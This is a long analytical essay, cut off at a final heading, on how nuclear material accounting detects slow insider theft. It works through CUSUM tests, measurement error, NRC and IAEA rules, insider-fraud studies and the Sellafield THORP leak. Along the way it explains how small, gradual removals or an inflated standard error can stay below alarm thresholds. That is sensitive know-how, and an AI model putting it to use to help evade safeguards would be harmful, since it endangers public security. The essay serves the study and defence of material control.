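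Sicherhan's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* describes a nuclear security model, built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for checks that may reveal a theft after the event, from daily checks to yearly audits. Sicherhan observes that an insider's method of falsifying an inventory is more likely to work again if it has worked once. Experts must therefore estimate two probabilities for each type of insider and each check: that the check detects the loss the first time, and that it does so the second time if it failed the first.

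It is hard to know what chance of success to assume from the third check onwards. Sicherhan compares three ways to continue from an example in which the first check has a 0.5 chance of success and the second only 0.1. He chooses one based on the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for failure rates that change over time. The last column shows the results of extending his equations to 60 checks.

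| Assumption | Third check | Fourth check | Detection within 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Declines gradually (Weibull) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Drops to zero | 0 | 0 | 55% |

If the chance of detection stays at 0.1 per daily check, detection is practically certain after two months. Practitioners judged this "overly optimistic", since a check that has just lost four fifths of its effectiveness will probably lose more. They did not base this on measurements, and Sicherhan calls the Weibull curve a "happy medium" between two extremes without claiming that data support it. All three rows have the same values for the first two checks, so a plant that tested its procedure only twice could not tell whether the overall chance of detection was 55 percent or 99.9 percent.

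The Oak Ridge National Laboratory module also acknowledges the problem. It calls for separate estimates for the first inventory and for later ones, although its formula includes only one Pi. Successive inventories are also linked because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it affects both results.

Dependence between attempts can also increase the thief's risk. Sicherhan allows that some methods of falsification are more likely to fail the more often an insider uses them. In that case, the formula understates the danger of repetition. According to the module, the overall chance of detection through the accounts also grows as more material goes missing.

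Which tendency is stronger probably depends on whether anyone keeps a record. Someone who judges each event by itself, and has accepted it once, has little reason to judge the next one differently, but someone who can look back over a month of entries may see a pattern that no single day would show. Changing who judges the events also helps. If the thief in the example met a randomly chosen guard at each removal instead of the same one, his risk would go back up from 44 to 64 percent, even if the guards were no better. Sicherhan lists rotating the inventory staff among the upgrades that a plant could test with his model.

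### Insider fraud in American finance

Known nuclear thefts are too few to test any of this, but embezzlement is common, and investigators often know when it started and ended. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 fraud cases from 2005 onwards, mostly at banks and other financial businesses in the United States. The Carnegie Mellon University team used case files from the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Insiders committed the fraud in 67 cases, and the other 13, which involved only outsiders, served as a comparison.

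Their main finding is that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. For the 47 insiders whose timelines they could reconstruct, an average of 32 months passed between the start of the fraud and its detection. Frauds that lasted less than 32 months cost the victim about $382,750 on average, and longer ones about $479,000. The slow cases averaged 132 fraudulent acts, or 58 if one case of 756 acts over 47 months is excluded.

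At first glance, this suggests that dividing a theft helps the thief. The organisations seemed fairly good at catching frauds that took a lot of money quickly, and worse at catching those that took less each month. Cummings and colleagues suggest one reason is that some checks apply only above a threshold, much like the sensor that cannot detect less than 300 grams. For example, a business might require a manager's approval for transactions above $10,000, and an insider who stays below that limit never triggers the check.

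If each act carried the same risk of detection, an average of 58 acts before detection would correspond to a risk of about 1.7 percent per act. An embezzler usually has no goal quantity and may continue until someone stops him, whereas a nuclear thief can stop once he has enough, as Smirnov did, while the odds are still in his favour.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, though. Cummings and colleagues say that the data show no definitive correlation between duration and loss. The slow frauds cost only 25 percent more on average, and the largest loss in the sample, $28 million, would have made either average far higher, so neither can include it. The two averages for the number of acts also imply that the count was known for only about nine or ten of the slow cases.

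The comparison is also partly circular. The slow group consists of frauds that lasted at least 32 months, so they necessarily escaped detection for longer. An employee who planned to steal $300 a month for years but was caught in the second month would count as a short case, if he appeared in the sample at all. He probably wouldn't, because almost everyone in the study was convicted in court, and victims often don't pursue small losses. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the people who tried to steal slowly and were caught early.

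The study also leaves out frauds that were never detected, because they have no case files. Leaving out early failures makes slow theft look safer for the thief than it is, while leaving out undetected thefts makes it look more dangerous. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that choosing prosecuted cases may have biased their sample, but their study cannot measure either gap.

The thief's job may explain how long a theft lasts as much as the size of each theft does. Among employees who were not managers, accountants lasted 41 months on average and took about $11,600 a month, while customer service staff lasted 10 months and took about $18,400 a month. Taking less each month may have helped the accountants last longer, but they were also often the only people checking the books, so they could probably have taken more and still outlasted the customer service staff. The study included only six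 accountants and fourteen customer service employees, too few to separate the two explanations.

*Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) draws on Carnegie Mellon's larger collection of more than 1,600 insider incidents, over a quarter of which involved fraud in finance. The average time from the start of the fraud to its detection had grown to 42 months. One of Miller's cases shows that a slow theft need not consist of small acts. A manager stole close to $50 million by issuing nearly 250 fraudulent cheques over almost 20 years, or about $200,000 per cheque. The manager had persuaded the employer to keep using an old computer system after a new one with better controls became available. Another manager, at a small bank, moved money between customers' accounts for five years to cover earlier thefts. That scheme collapsed when the manager went into hospital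 and could no longer conceal the thefts. A thief who takes everything at once doesn't have to maintain a deception for five years. The formula includes this disadvantage of repetition only if the analyst builds it into the probabilities.

A broader survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, suggests that such long frauds are unusual. The median scheme lasted 12 months, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown. A third lasted less than six months and only 5 percent more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran beyond five years, which is 28 times the loss over at least ten times the duration. The long frauds therefore don't appear to have been especially "low", and may have lasted because nobody was in a position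 to notice them.

These durations also allow a rough check on the independence assumption. If every fraudster faced the same constant risk of detection each month, a median of 12 months would mean that 29 percent of frauds ended within six months and 3 percent lasted more than five years. The reported shares, a third and 5 percent, are both somewhat higher. One would expect an excess at both ends if some employees faced much weaker checks than others, or if checks that had failed once kept failing. The differences are small, however, and the ACFE data, like the Carnegie Mellon study, omit frauds that are still running, which would lengthen the tail most.

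## What material accounting can detect, and how late

In the combined formula, Pi is the chance that the accounts reveal a loss in a single balance period. For powders and liquids, it depends mainly on the size of the loss relative to the plant's measurement error. Accounts that would almost certainly reveal a theft within one month may well miss the same amount stolen over a year.

### The inventory difference

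At the end of each period, staff measure the stock and the accountants calculate

inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The closing inventory is the amount staff find. If a plant starts the month with 100 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 38 kg and then measures 101.4 kg, its inventory difference is 0.6 kg. eCFR's *Definitions*, in the online US federal regulations, gives the same equation but counts shipments, measured waste and discharges to the environment as removals.

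The accountants then adjust the books to match the measured stock, which becomes the opening inventory for the next period. Half a kilogram stolen in January affects only January's difference, because February starts from whatever was left. When a theft is spread over many months, nobody sees the total loss unless someone adds up the monthly differences.

Accounting is much easier at a plant that handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies. According to the IAEA's 2015 guide on accounting, the inventory difference there should be zero. Any other result means that an item is lost, stolen or misplaced, or that the records are poor. Even in a plutonium store, where radioactive decay slowly reduces the stock, operators can calculate the decay and bring the difference back to zero. The delay in detecting a theft at these sites depends on how often someone checks the items and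 their seals.

Accountants at a plant that dissolves, grinds or mixes its material can't expect the difference between recorded and measured amounts to be zero. To decide whether a difference of 0.6 kg is unusual, they need to know how much the difference varies when nobody is stealing.

### Random error, bias and hold-up

Random error is the scatter in repeated measurements. If a technician weighs the same can ten times, the readings will differ slightly, some too high and some too low. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, as when a scale always reads 0.1 percent heavy. Random errors partly cancel out over many measurements, whereas a constant bias adds up. The standard error of the inventory difference combines the measurement errors in all four terms and indicates how far from zero the difference will typically be when nothing has been stolen.

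Hold-up is material that stays in pipes, filters and other equipment. If staff don't measure it, it looks like a loss, and if it comes loose later, the plant appears to gain material. Before an inventory, staff usually stop the process and clean out the equipment as far as they can. They then try to measure what remains, but the IAEA warns that this may be difficult and the result very uncertain.

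In 1994 a large discrepancy became public at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The plutonium had built up inside the process equipment, which is called hold-up, and had not been stolen. An inventory difference cannot distinguish hold-up from theft, because powder stuck in a glove box leaves the same gap in the accounts as powder in someone's bag, so the only way to tell which has happened is to find the powder.

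The IAEA tells plants to base their estimates of hold-up (material left in pipes and other equipment) and unmeasured losses on earlier engineering studies, never on the gap in the accounts that they are trying to explain. If a plant assumed that the missing amount was in the pipes, its estimate would hide any theft. An allowance fixed in advance can also hide a theft if it is too generous, as Leonid Smirnov's case showed.

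The IAEA also notes that the calculated standard error may leave out recording mistakes, changes in hold-up and unmeasured losses. In that case, the inventory difference will vary more than calculated, and the plant will have more false alarms than planned.

### Six kilograms in a month or in a year

Suppose a plant calculates its inventory difference every month with a standard error of 1 kg, and investigates any difference above 3 kg. If the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, and nobody steals anything, the chance of a false alarm is 0.13 percent in a given month and about 1.6 percent over a year.

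A thief who takes 6 kg in one month raises the expected difference from zero to 6 kg. He escapes the alarm only if measurement error lowers the result by at least 3 kg, so the plant detects the loss 99.9 percent of the time.

If he takes 0.5 kg a month instead, the expected difference is only 0.5 kg. Measurement error would have to add another 2.5 kg to trigger the alarm, which happens in 0.6 percent of months. Over twelve months he takes 6 kg, and the chance of at least one alarm is about 7 percent. Even if an alarm sounds, only 0.5 kg of the apparent loss of over 3 kg is real, so the investigators may well conclude that it was a measurement problem.

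One remedy is to add up the twelve differences. The theft then contributes 6 kg to the total, as in the one-month case, but the size of the error in the total depends on which measurements cause it.

Suppose most of the error comes from measuring the stock. If staff overstate March's closing inventory by 0.7 kg, March's difference comes out 0.7 kg too low. The same figure is April's opening inventory, so April's difference comes out 0.7 kg too high, and the two errors cancel in the sum. Over the year, the errors in all eleven intermediate inventories cancel this way, leaving only those in the first opening inventory and the last closing inventory. The standard error of the yearly total is therefore still about 1 kg, and a loss of 6 kg is obvious.

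If most of the error instead comes from measuring receipts and shipments, and each month's error is independent of the others, the variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. The standard error after twelve months is then the monthly figure multiplied by the square root of 12, or about 3.5 kg, so a loss of 6 kg is less than two standard errors.

| Main source of error | Standard error of the yearly total | Alarm at three standard errors | Chance of detecting a 6 kg loss |
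|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory measurements | 1.0 kg | 3.0 kg | 99.9% |
| Equal shares of each | 2.5 kg | 7.6 kg | 26% |
| Independent errors in receipts and shipments | 3.5 kg | 10.4 kg | 10% |

In the bottom row, the plant could keep its alarm threshold at 3 kg and detect the loss 81 percent of the time, but it would have a false alarm in 19 percent of years.

In this case, the chance of detection improves slowly with time, because the stolen total grows in proportion to time while the random error grows with the square root of time. The expected loss doesn't reach three standard errors until month 36, when the thief has taken 18 kg.

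Bias is worse because it accumulates steadily, as the theft does. A bias of 0.1 kg a month adds up to 1.2 kg over a year, and a bias of 0.5 kg a month would look exactly like the theft. More months of data can't distinguish the two. The plant has to check its instruments against reference standards or find the source of the loss by other means.

### The cumulative-sum test

A test on the yearly total can raise an alarm only at the end of the year. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test is sequential, meaning that it adds up evidence over successive observations and can raise an alarm after any of them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory teaches it as a standard way to look for protracted theft in a series of inventory differences.

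The simplest version has four steps:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. Each month, add the inventory difference and subtract a fixed allowance. A common choice is half the monthly loss the plant wants to detect, here 0.25 kg.
3. If the result is below zero, reset it to zero, so that a run of low months can't build up a credit that hides a later theft.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum passes a chosen level, here 3 kg.

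In this invented series of differences, the thief takes 0.5 kg every month:

| Month | Inventory difference (kg) | Cumulative sum (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.35 |
| 6 | −0.3 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3.20 (alarm) |

The largest single difference is 1.6 kg, far below the monthly alarm threshold. The cumulative sum still raises an alarm in month 8, when 4 kg are gone.

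This series is kind to the plant, and the result depends heavily on where the plant sets the alarm. A low level detects the theft sooner but leads to more false alarms. A standard approximation gives the following averages for independent monthly errors of 1 kg and a theft of 0.5 kg a month:

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the theft | Stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
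| Cumulative sum, alarm at 3 kg | 3 years | 10 months | 5 kg |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 5 kg | 12 years | 17 months | 8.5 kg |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 8 kg | about 60 years | 29 months | 14 kg |
| Single month above 3 kg | about 60 years | 13 years | 80 kg |

The bottom two rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same false-alarm rate. The cumulative sum detects the slow theft more than five times as fast as the other test. But even the most sensitive setting takes 10 months on average to detect it, and a thief needs only 12 months to take 6 kg.

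A plant that uses a cumulative sum still needs its monthly alarm. If the sum is at zero and someone takes 6 kg at once, the sum rises to an expected 5.75 kg, which is below the alarm level of 8 kg. With the sum alone, the plant would probably miss this theft, which the monthly alarm would almost always detect.

The test also depends on guessing roughly how fast the thief steals. If he takes 0.2 kg a month, less than the allowance, the sum does not tend to rise. With the alarm at 8 kg, he would go undetected for nearly ten years on average and take about 23 kg. With a smaller allowance, the test would detect him sooner, but it would need a higher alarm level to keep the false-alarm rate the same, and would then be slower to detect faster thefts.

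Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists other patterns that could trigger an alarm, including a change in slope, a series of results close to the limit, and a change in how much the process varies. It also warns that hold-up can shift the average difference away from zero, and that modified equipment or a change in the environment can alter the variance. A plant that doesn't account for these effects may spend time investigating alarms with harmless causes, such as a new pump.

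The link between successive inventories can help the plant detect the slow theft. When inventory errors dominate, the error in a simple running total stays near 1 kg, as in the yearly calculation, so the accountants can set an alarm at 3 kg and expect the slow theft to trigger it after about six months.

### How American rules divide the two kinds of loss

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Its rules for plants with the most sensitive material are in *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material* (eCFR, Title 10, Part 74). The rules measure material in formula kilograms, which count a gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 times a gram of uranium-235. Five formula kilograms, the amount that matters most in these rules, equals 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium.

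| Type of loss | What the plant must do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt loss of five formula kilograms from a process | Have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting it | 3 working days or 7 calendar days, depending on the material |
| Missing items totalling five formula kilograms | Have at least a 99 percent chance of detecting it | 3 working days to 60 calendar days, depending on the material and location |
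| A pattern of losses from a process | Analyse trends in the test results | No fixed deadline |
| Any loss that remains at the next inventory | Investigate a difference above both three standard errors and 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of U-235 | Inventory every six months, with 45 days to calculate the result |

The rules specify an amount, a probability and a deadline for detecting an abrupt loss. They also require trend analysis to find patterns of losses, but specify none of the three for it. A theft that starts the day after an inventory could go on for six months before the next one, longer than the three and a half months Smirnov needed, and the accountants then have another month and a half to work out the difference.

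The plant must also investigate any difference within a single process that exceeds both three standard deviations and 25 g. This may catch smaller thefts, but the rule still applies to one result at a time. Two other requirements set limits on running totals. Research operations that are exempt from normal process monitoring must investigate cumulative differences above three formula kilograms within an inventory period. Plants must also look for bias if the net difference over six months between what suppliers say they shipped and what the plant measured on arrival exceeds one formula kilogram or 0.1 percent of receipts, whichever is larger.

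eCFR defines an abrupt loss as one that occurs between two consecutive tests of the material, which differs slightly from the IAEA definition. If a thief takes ten small portions between Monday's test and Thursday's, the loss is abrupt under the American definition, but the IAEA would call it protracted theft. The more often a plant tests, the more thefts count as protracted rather than abrupt. The American definition is sensible for an accountant, who sees only the total loss between tests.

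The rules also allow more time when the thief would have to work slowly. Material in containers holding less than 50 formula grams each falls into a less urgent category because someone would need "protracted diversions" to accumulate five formula kilograms. The deadline for detecting an abrupt loss of this material from a process is seven calendar days instead of three working days. The longer deadline is reasonable given the lower urgency, but it doesn't make the theft easier to detect.

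For countable items, stealing in small portions can make the theft easier to detect, because each additional container the thief takes or opens gives staff another chance to find it. Suppose a plant has 1,000 identical sealed containers and checks a random sample. If the thief has taken five formula kilograms in a single container, staff have to check 990 containers to have a 99 percent chance of detecting the theft. If the same amount is spread across ten containers, at 500 g each, they need to check about 370, and if it is spread across a hundred, at 50 g each, only 43. This works only if the theft leaves a missing container or a broken seal.

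Bulk material has to be measured rather than counted, and the permitted error grows with the amount a plant handles. The rules limit the standard error of the inventory difference to less than 0.1 percent of the active inventory, which is roughly all the material in stock or moving in and out during the period. With an active inventory of 1,000 kg of U-235, the standard error could be almost 1 kg and the alarm threshold, set at three standard errors, almost 3 kg. At around 1,700 kg, the alarm threshold could reach 5 kg, which is the formula quantity the government uses as its own threshold. A plant that large could comply with the rules on measurement quality and still have only an even chance of detecting the loss of a formula quantity.

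Nevertheless, the NRC describes physical inventories as the most reliable way to detect protracted losses, though it says process and item monitoring detect losses sooner. Process monitoring covers only a small part of the plant, whereas an inventory checks all of it, including places where nobody expected a loss.

### Government sites and international guidance

Sites owned by the US Department of Energy follow a separate order, the department's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), which replaced Order 474.2 and grades its requirements by the type and quantity of material. The highest category starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of U-235 in pure metal, and at 6 kg of plutonium or 20 kg of U-235 in high-grade materials such as oxides. Sites categorize separate quantities by their combined total unless they have shown that nobody could credibly bring them together. This rule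 covers theft of small amounts from several places, at least when a site decides how strictly to control its material.

The order applies the same reasoning to very small items. A site normally has to account for plutonium or enriched uranium in amounts of one gram or more. It also needs an accounting programme for smaller items if similar ones could add up to a gram or more in one room or building. Each site must define performance goals and describe its system in a plan that a federal official approves. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) gives that office's sites a separate framework that allows them more freedom in how they achieve the required results.

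The IAEA's 2015 guide tells plants to cover both abrupt and protracted theft, but lets each state decide how much missing material a plant must be able to detect, how quickly, and how often it must take inventory. It says that an inventory "may not always ensure the timely detection" of a theft. It also recommends looking at the cumulative inventory difference over several periods, with limits set by the state. Leaving the numbers open is understandable because threats and plants vary so much, but a country can follow the guide without ever requiring a test strong enough to detect a slow theft.

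International safeguards use much of the same mathematics as national material accounting, but their adversary is the state itself, which might divert material from a civilian plant to a weapons programme and order the whole staff to help conceal it. By contrast, a national system can presume that managers and staff generally follow government policy, so any diversion is likely to be small and the work of one or a few people, according to a 1966 description quoted in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017).

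The two systems therefore set different targets. International safeguards base theirs on the approximate amount needed for a nuclear explosive and the time needed to convert the material into metal. For insider theft, Kikuchi wants the national authority to base the amount and the deadline on the threats the country faces and the harm the stolen material could do. The IAEA notes that the areas over which a plant accounts for its material are also often smaller for nuclear security than for safeguards, because a security investigator needs to know which part of the plant the material went missing from.

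### The leak at Sellafield

In 2005 the accounts at THORP, a plant at Sellafield in England that recovered uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, revealed a large accidental loss. A pipe had broken at the tank where staff weighed the dissolved fuel for the accounts, and the liquid had run onto the floor of a sealed, heavily shielded cell. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, summarizing the official British investigation, puts the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22,000 kg of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) gives the same volume but only about 19 tonnes of dissolved material. By the American formula, 160 kg of plutonium is 80 times the amount that a plant should detect within days if it disappears abruptly.

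The leak nevertheless went unnoticed for about eight months, according to British nuclear inspectors' findings reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. A level gauge in the cell should have detected the liquid, but it was stuck. The accounts alerted the operator instead, "albeit rather slowly", the article reports.

THORP's accountants compared the material entering the plant with the material they could account for at the end of each campaign, or batch of processing. They expected the two to agree within 0.45 percent. Modern Power Systems gives the sequence of results from the operator's inquiry:

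| Date | Difference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 0.59% | None that stopped the leak |
| March 2005 | 3% | An independent check confirmed it, but staff assumed an error and carried on |
| 13 April 2005 | 3.9% | Further calculations |
| 14 April 2005 | 9% | Further calculations |
| 18 April 2005 | Loss traced over three campaigns | Shutdown |

(Modern Power Systems dates the first result to August 2005, which must be a slip, since a camera inspection had found the leak that April.)

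The first result was only about 1.3 times the normal margin and, understandably, led to no action. The March result was almost seven times the margin, and someone had checked it independently. By then the accounts clearly showed a discrepancy, but the response failed. A more sensitive statistical test might have detected the problem earlier, but it wouldn't have helped people who were prepared to explain away a discrepancy of 3 percent.

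THORP is practical evidence that accounting can detect a loss of material, as Kikuchi says, but the loss was very large and nobody was trying to hide it. A thief would aim to stay within the 0.45 percent margin. The leaked liquid contained about 7.3 kg of plutonium per tonne of uranium. If the same margin applied to plutonium, about 33 g could go missing for each tonne of uranium processed without the accounts looking unusual. After 61 tonnes, that would come to 2 kg, or five formula kilograms. This liquid was too radioactive for anyone to carry off in a flask, but a plant that handles purified powder has no such protection.

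### The case for faster accounting, and its price

Kikuchi argues that every nuclear accounting system should include a quantitative and timely test for protracted theft. He says that checks on people, such as security clearances and two-person rules, offer limited assurance because terrorists could force almost anyone to cooperate by taking their family hostage. Physical protection doesn't require measuring how much material is present. The IAEA's accounting guide does, but it notes that inventories may be late and doesn't specify how often to take them. It recommends monitoring items and processes in the meantime, which Kikuchi considers useful but vulnerable to thefts of small amounts.

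Kikuchi proposes near-real-time accounting. Instruments in the process continually update the records, and staff balance the accounts often, using estimates for material they can't measure while the plant is running. The idea grew out of American systems for domestic use in the 1970s. It later became part of international safeguards, and several Japanese plants that handle plutonium in bulk already use it for that purpose. Kikuchi wants to use it again to catch thieves, with smaller accounting areas and more frequent inventories. Japan's national inspectors, who already visit these plants to check the accounts, could do the same for nuclear security.

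The proposal works best against abrupt theft, because a plant that balances its books every day can notice a large loss the next day. It helps less against slow theft. If the plant in the 6 kg example balanced its books weekly instead of monthly, it would get results sooner, but its evidence about the total loss would be no more precise. If errors in receipts and shipments dominate, each week's error is smaller, but so is each week's theft, and the errors still add up to about 3.5 kg over the year. If inventory errors dominate, the extra inventories cancel in the yearly total, just as the monthly ones did.

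Balancing the books over smaller areas can bring a bigger gain. If the same plant is divided into four equal areas with independent errors, each area has a monthly standard error of 0.5 kg. Its yearly standard error is about 1.7 kg if errors in receipts and shipments dominate. A thief who takes all 6 kg from one area is detected 68 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when the plant balances its books only as a whole. If he takes 1.5 kg from each area instead, the chance that any of the four raises an alarm is only about 6 percent, so the plant still has to test the combined total as well as each area. The 68 percent is also an overestimate, because measuring material as it moves between areas adds further errors.

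Kikuchi doesn't estimate what this would cost. A full inventory usually means stopping production and cleaning out equipment, so a plant can't do it every week. Estimating the material in process avoids the shutdown but brings back the uncertainty about hold-up. More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A plant that tests ten processes on each of 250 working days, with alarms at three standard errors, can expect three or four false alarms a year, and someone has to investigate each one. If the estimated abrupt loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the eCFR requires the plant to suspend the related processing, although a continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff check for mistakes.

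These costs are easier to justify at a plant that processes large amounts of plutonium or HEU as powder than at one that stores sealed items, where better seals and more frequent counts would probably achieve more for less money. Even at the powder plant, I would prioritize accurate measurement over speed, because faster calculation with the same measurement errors makes slow theft only slightly easier to detect.

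Faster accounting also depends on measurements that insiders haven't tampered with. The IAEA warns that an insider might manipulate the inventory difference or its standard error to cover up a theft. A technician who makes the measurements less precise could raise the standard error from 1 kg to 2 kg without falsifying any stock records. An alarm set at three standard errors would then go off at 6 kg instead of 3 kg. The American cap on the standard error limits such manipulation, because a plant must investigate and report a standard error that reaches 0.1 percent of its active inventory.

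## Detecting a slow theft before it is complete

An alarm from the accounts may come late in a slow theft and still leave time to stop it. At the plant that loses 0.5 kg a month, the most sensitive cumulative-sum test took ten months on average to raise an alarm, and by then the thief had 5 kg. If his goal quantity is 6 kg, the plant still has two months to stop him. Under paragraph 4.88 of the IAEA guide, an effective response likewise depends on detecting a protracted theft before the insider accumulates a "target quantity", on or off the site.

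The plant succeeds if

rate of theft × (time until the alarm + time until someone stops the thief) < goal quantity

The time between the alarm and stopping the thief corresponds to the guards' response time in path analysis, but it includes recounting, interviews and searches, and may last months. If it takes three months in this example, the alarm has to come before month nine, and the average alarm comes a month too late.

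Stealing more slowly gives the plant more time but also makes the loss harder to detect, and the second effect can outweigh the first. In the cumulative-sum example, the slower thief had taken more than the faster one by the time the alarm went off.

### Four premises

The argument works if the plant knows the goal quantity, there is only one thief, he starts with nothing, and the alarm leads to him, but each of these assumptions is open to doubt.

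A plant has to guess a thief's goal quantity, the amount he intends to steal. Leonid Smirnov took his figure from a newspaper. The 1,538 grams he stole contained about 1.4 kg of U-235, or 28 percent of the five formula kilograms in the American rules. A plant that judged timeliness by those rules would have counted an alarm on the day after his last theft as early, although he had already finished. Someone who wants a sample to sell, or material to blackmail an employer with, may also need far less than a bomb-maker would. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has analysts specify how many acquisitions it takes to reach the goal quantity in each scenario, so they can repeat the calculation with smaller goals. This is sensible, but smaller goals take fewer acts to reach, and if the goal is small enough, the theft is over before any inventory takes place.

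Several thieves can supply one buyer. If three people each take 0.5 kg a month, the buyer has 6 kg after four months. If all three work at the same plant, it loses 1.5 kg a month, which is much easier to detect than a loss of 0.5 kg. If they work at three different plants, each plant loses only 2 kg over the four months, and its operators may never learn that it contributed to a complete theft.

The thief may also have taken or bought material before the plant began testing for slow theft. The plant can't tell from an alarm when the theft began, and it adjusts its books to the measured stock after every inventory, so later inventory differences don't include earlier losses. If a thief already had 4 kg when the plant introduced its cumulative-sum test, he would need only four more months, and an alarm in month five would be too late even though it seemed early. Accountants can look for earlier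 thefts by running the test on old inventory differences, but these don't show what the thief bought or stole elsewhere.

Finally, an alarm has to lead to the culprit or at least prevent further theft. The IAEA warns that an insider who isn't identified at the time of a suspicious act may be difficult to pick out later from the other insiders. He might also commit a single act, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and start again if the investigators find nothing and close the case. The plant can make this harder without knowing who he is by locking up the material, changing shifts or adding a second person to each job. But he may learn of the investigation before the plant makes these changes and take whatever he still needs in one trip, so the guards have to be ready for an abrupt theft.

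A plant may not know how much a thief wants, whether others are also stealing, or whether the thief already has a stock. It can allow for this by planning to detect the loss of a smaller quantity, but that does not help if nobody follows up an alarm, as happened at THORP.

### A race against recurring checks

Durán estimates how often recurring checks would reveal a theft before the thief finishes. In her model, the thief moves an item from the storage area to the rest of the site and then out through the gate, while staff carry out routine checks that may reveal that it is missing. Once a check reveals this, the plant switches from normal operation to searching, and people are more likely to spot the item on its way out.

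In Durán's main example, the manager in charge of material control at an imaginary plant takes an item from a storage bunker and hides it in an office. He drives it out when the radiation detector at the gate is down for monthly maintenance. He takes material only once, so this is not protracted theft in the IAEA's sense, and the missing amount never grows. But detection still has a deadline, as it does in a slow theft. The deadline is the day the item leaves the site in her model, and the day the thief completes his total in the goal-quantity argument.

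Durán bases her estimates of how often checks fail on a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann on human error in nuclear power plants. According to the handbook, someone who does a routine check from a written list misses an error 10 percent of the time. The figure is 1 percent for a special measurement and 50 percent for someone checking a partner's routine work. She matches these tasks to accounting checks, which gives a daily administrative check a 90 percent chance of detecting a missing item and a physical inventory a 99 percent chance. The handbook covers honest mistakes, such as a valve left open after maintenance, so its figures probably understate how often checks fail when someone is hiding the loss.

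A person who overlooks a missing item on Monday will probably overlook it again on Tuesday. Durán uses an equation from the handbook for this dependence between checks:

chance that the next check misses = (1 + a × chance that the last check missed) ÷ (1 + a)

After each miss, the chance of detection is multiplied by a ÷ (1 + a), where a is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for moderate, 19 for low and infinite for zero dependence. The chance falls to zero with complete dependence, by half with high dependence, by a seventh with moderate dependence and by a twentieth with low dependence. It stays the same with zero dependence.

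Suppose staff check once a day and the thief is equally likely to move the item out of the storage area on any of 30 days. For each day, Durán multiplies the chance that staff first notice the loss on that day by the chance that the item is still there, and then adds up the results. If the first check has a 0.02 chance of detection and dependence is moderate, day 1 contributes 0.02. Day 2 contributes 0.98 × 0.017 × 29/30, or about 0.016. The total over all 30 days is 0.106. Her other results are:

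| Dependence between checks | First check detects with probability 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| High | 0.038 | 0.699 | 0.997 |
| Moderate | 0.106 | 0.939 | 0.999 |
| Low | 0.180 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Zero | 0.258 | 0.967 | 0.999 |

The lowest starting value in her version is 0.02, which the caption mistakenly gives as 0.20. With complete dependence, only the first check counts, so the result must equal the starting value, and the result is 0.020.

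Improving the checks makes more difference here than changing who does them. A single check with a 0.50 chance of detection is more likely to detect the theft than thirty independent checks with a 0.02 chance each. However, a plant may find it much easier to change who does a check than to make the check 25 times as effective.

Thirty independent checks, each with a 0.02 chance of detecting the loss, should detect it 45 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45. The table's figure is only 0.258 because the thief may leave before most of the checks take place. A thief who needs all 30 days to complete his total can't leave early, so 45 percent is the right figure for him if the checks are independent. With moderate dependence between checks, the chance of detection by day 30 is only 13 percent in Durán's day-by-day results. The same equation gives 27 percent with low dependence, 4 percent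 with high dependence and 2 percent with complete dependence.

Continuing the checks for more days hardly improves these results unless dependence is zero, in which case the chance of detection keeps rising towards certainty. Otherwise it never exceeds about 33 percent with low dependence, 13 percent with moderate and 4 percent with high. This is a serious problem for the goal-quantity argument, because a long theft helps the plant only if later checks can find what earlier ones missed.

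In a real protracted theft, later checks may be more likely to detect the loss because it has grown. Durán's model cannot show whether this outweighs staff's tendency to repeat their mistakes, because the item in her model is missing from the start and the loss is no larger on day 30 than on day 1.

Durán calls some of the 0.02 values artificially low, because no real plant would be allowed to operate with such poor protection. That is fair for countable items, which staff can look for by number. For small portions of powder, though, 0.02 may be too high. When the thief took 0.5 kg a month, the probability that the monthly alarm would go off was only 0.006.

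### Five timelines

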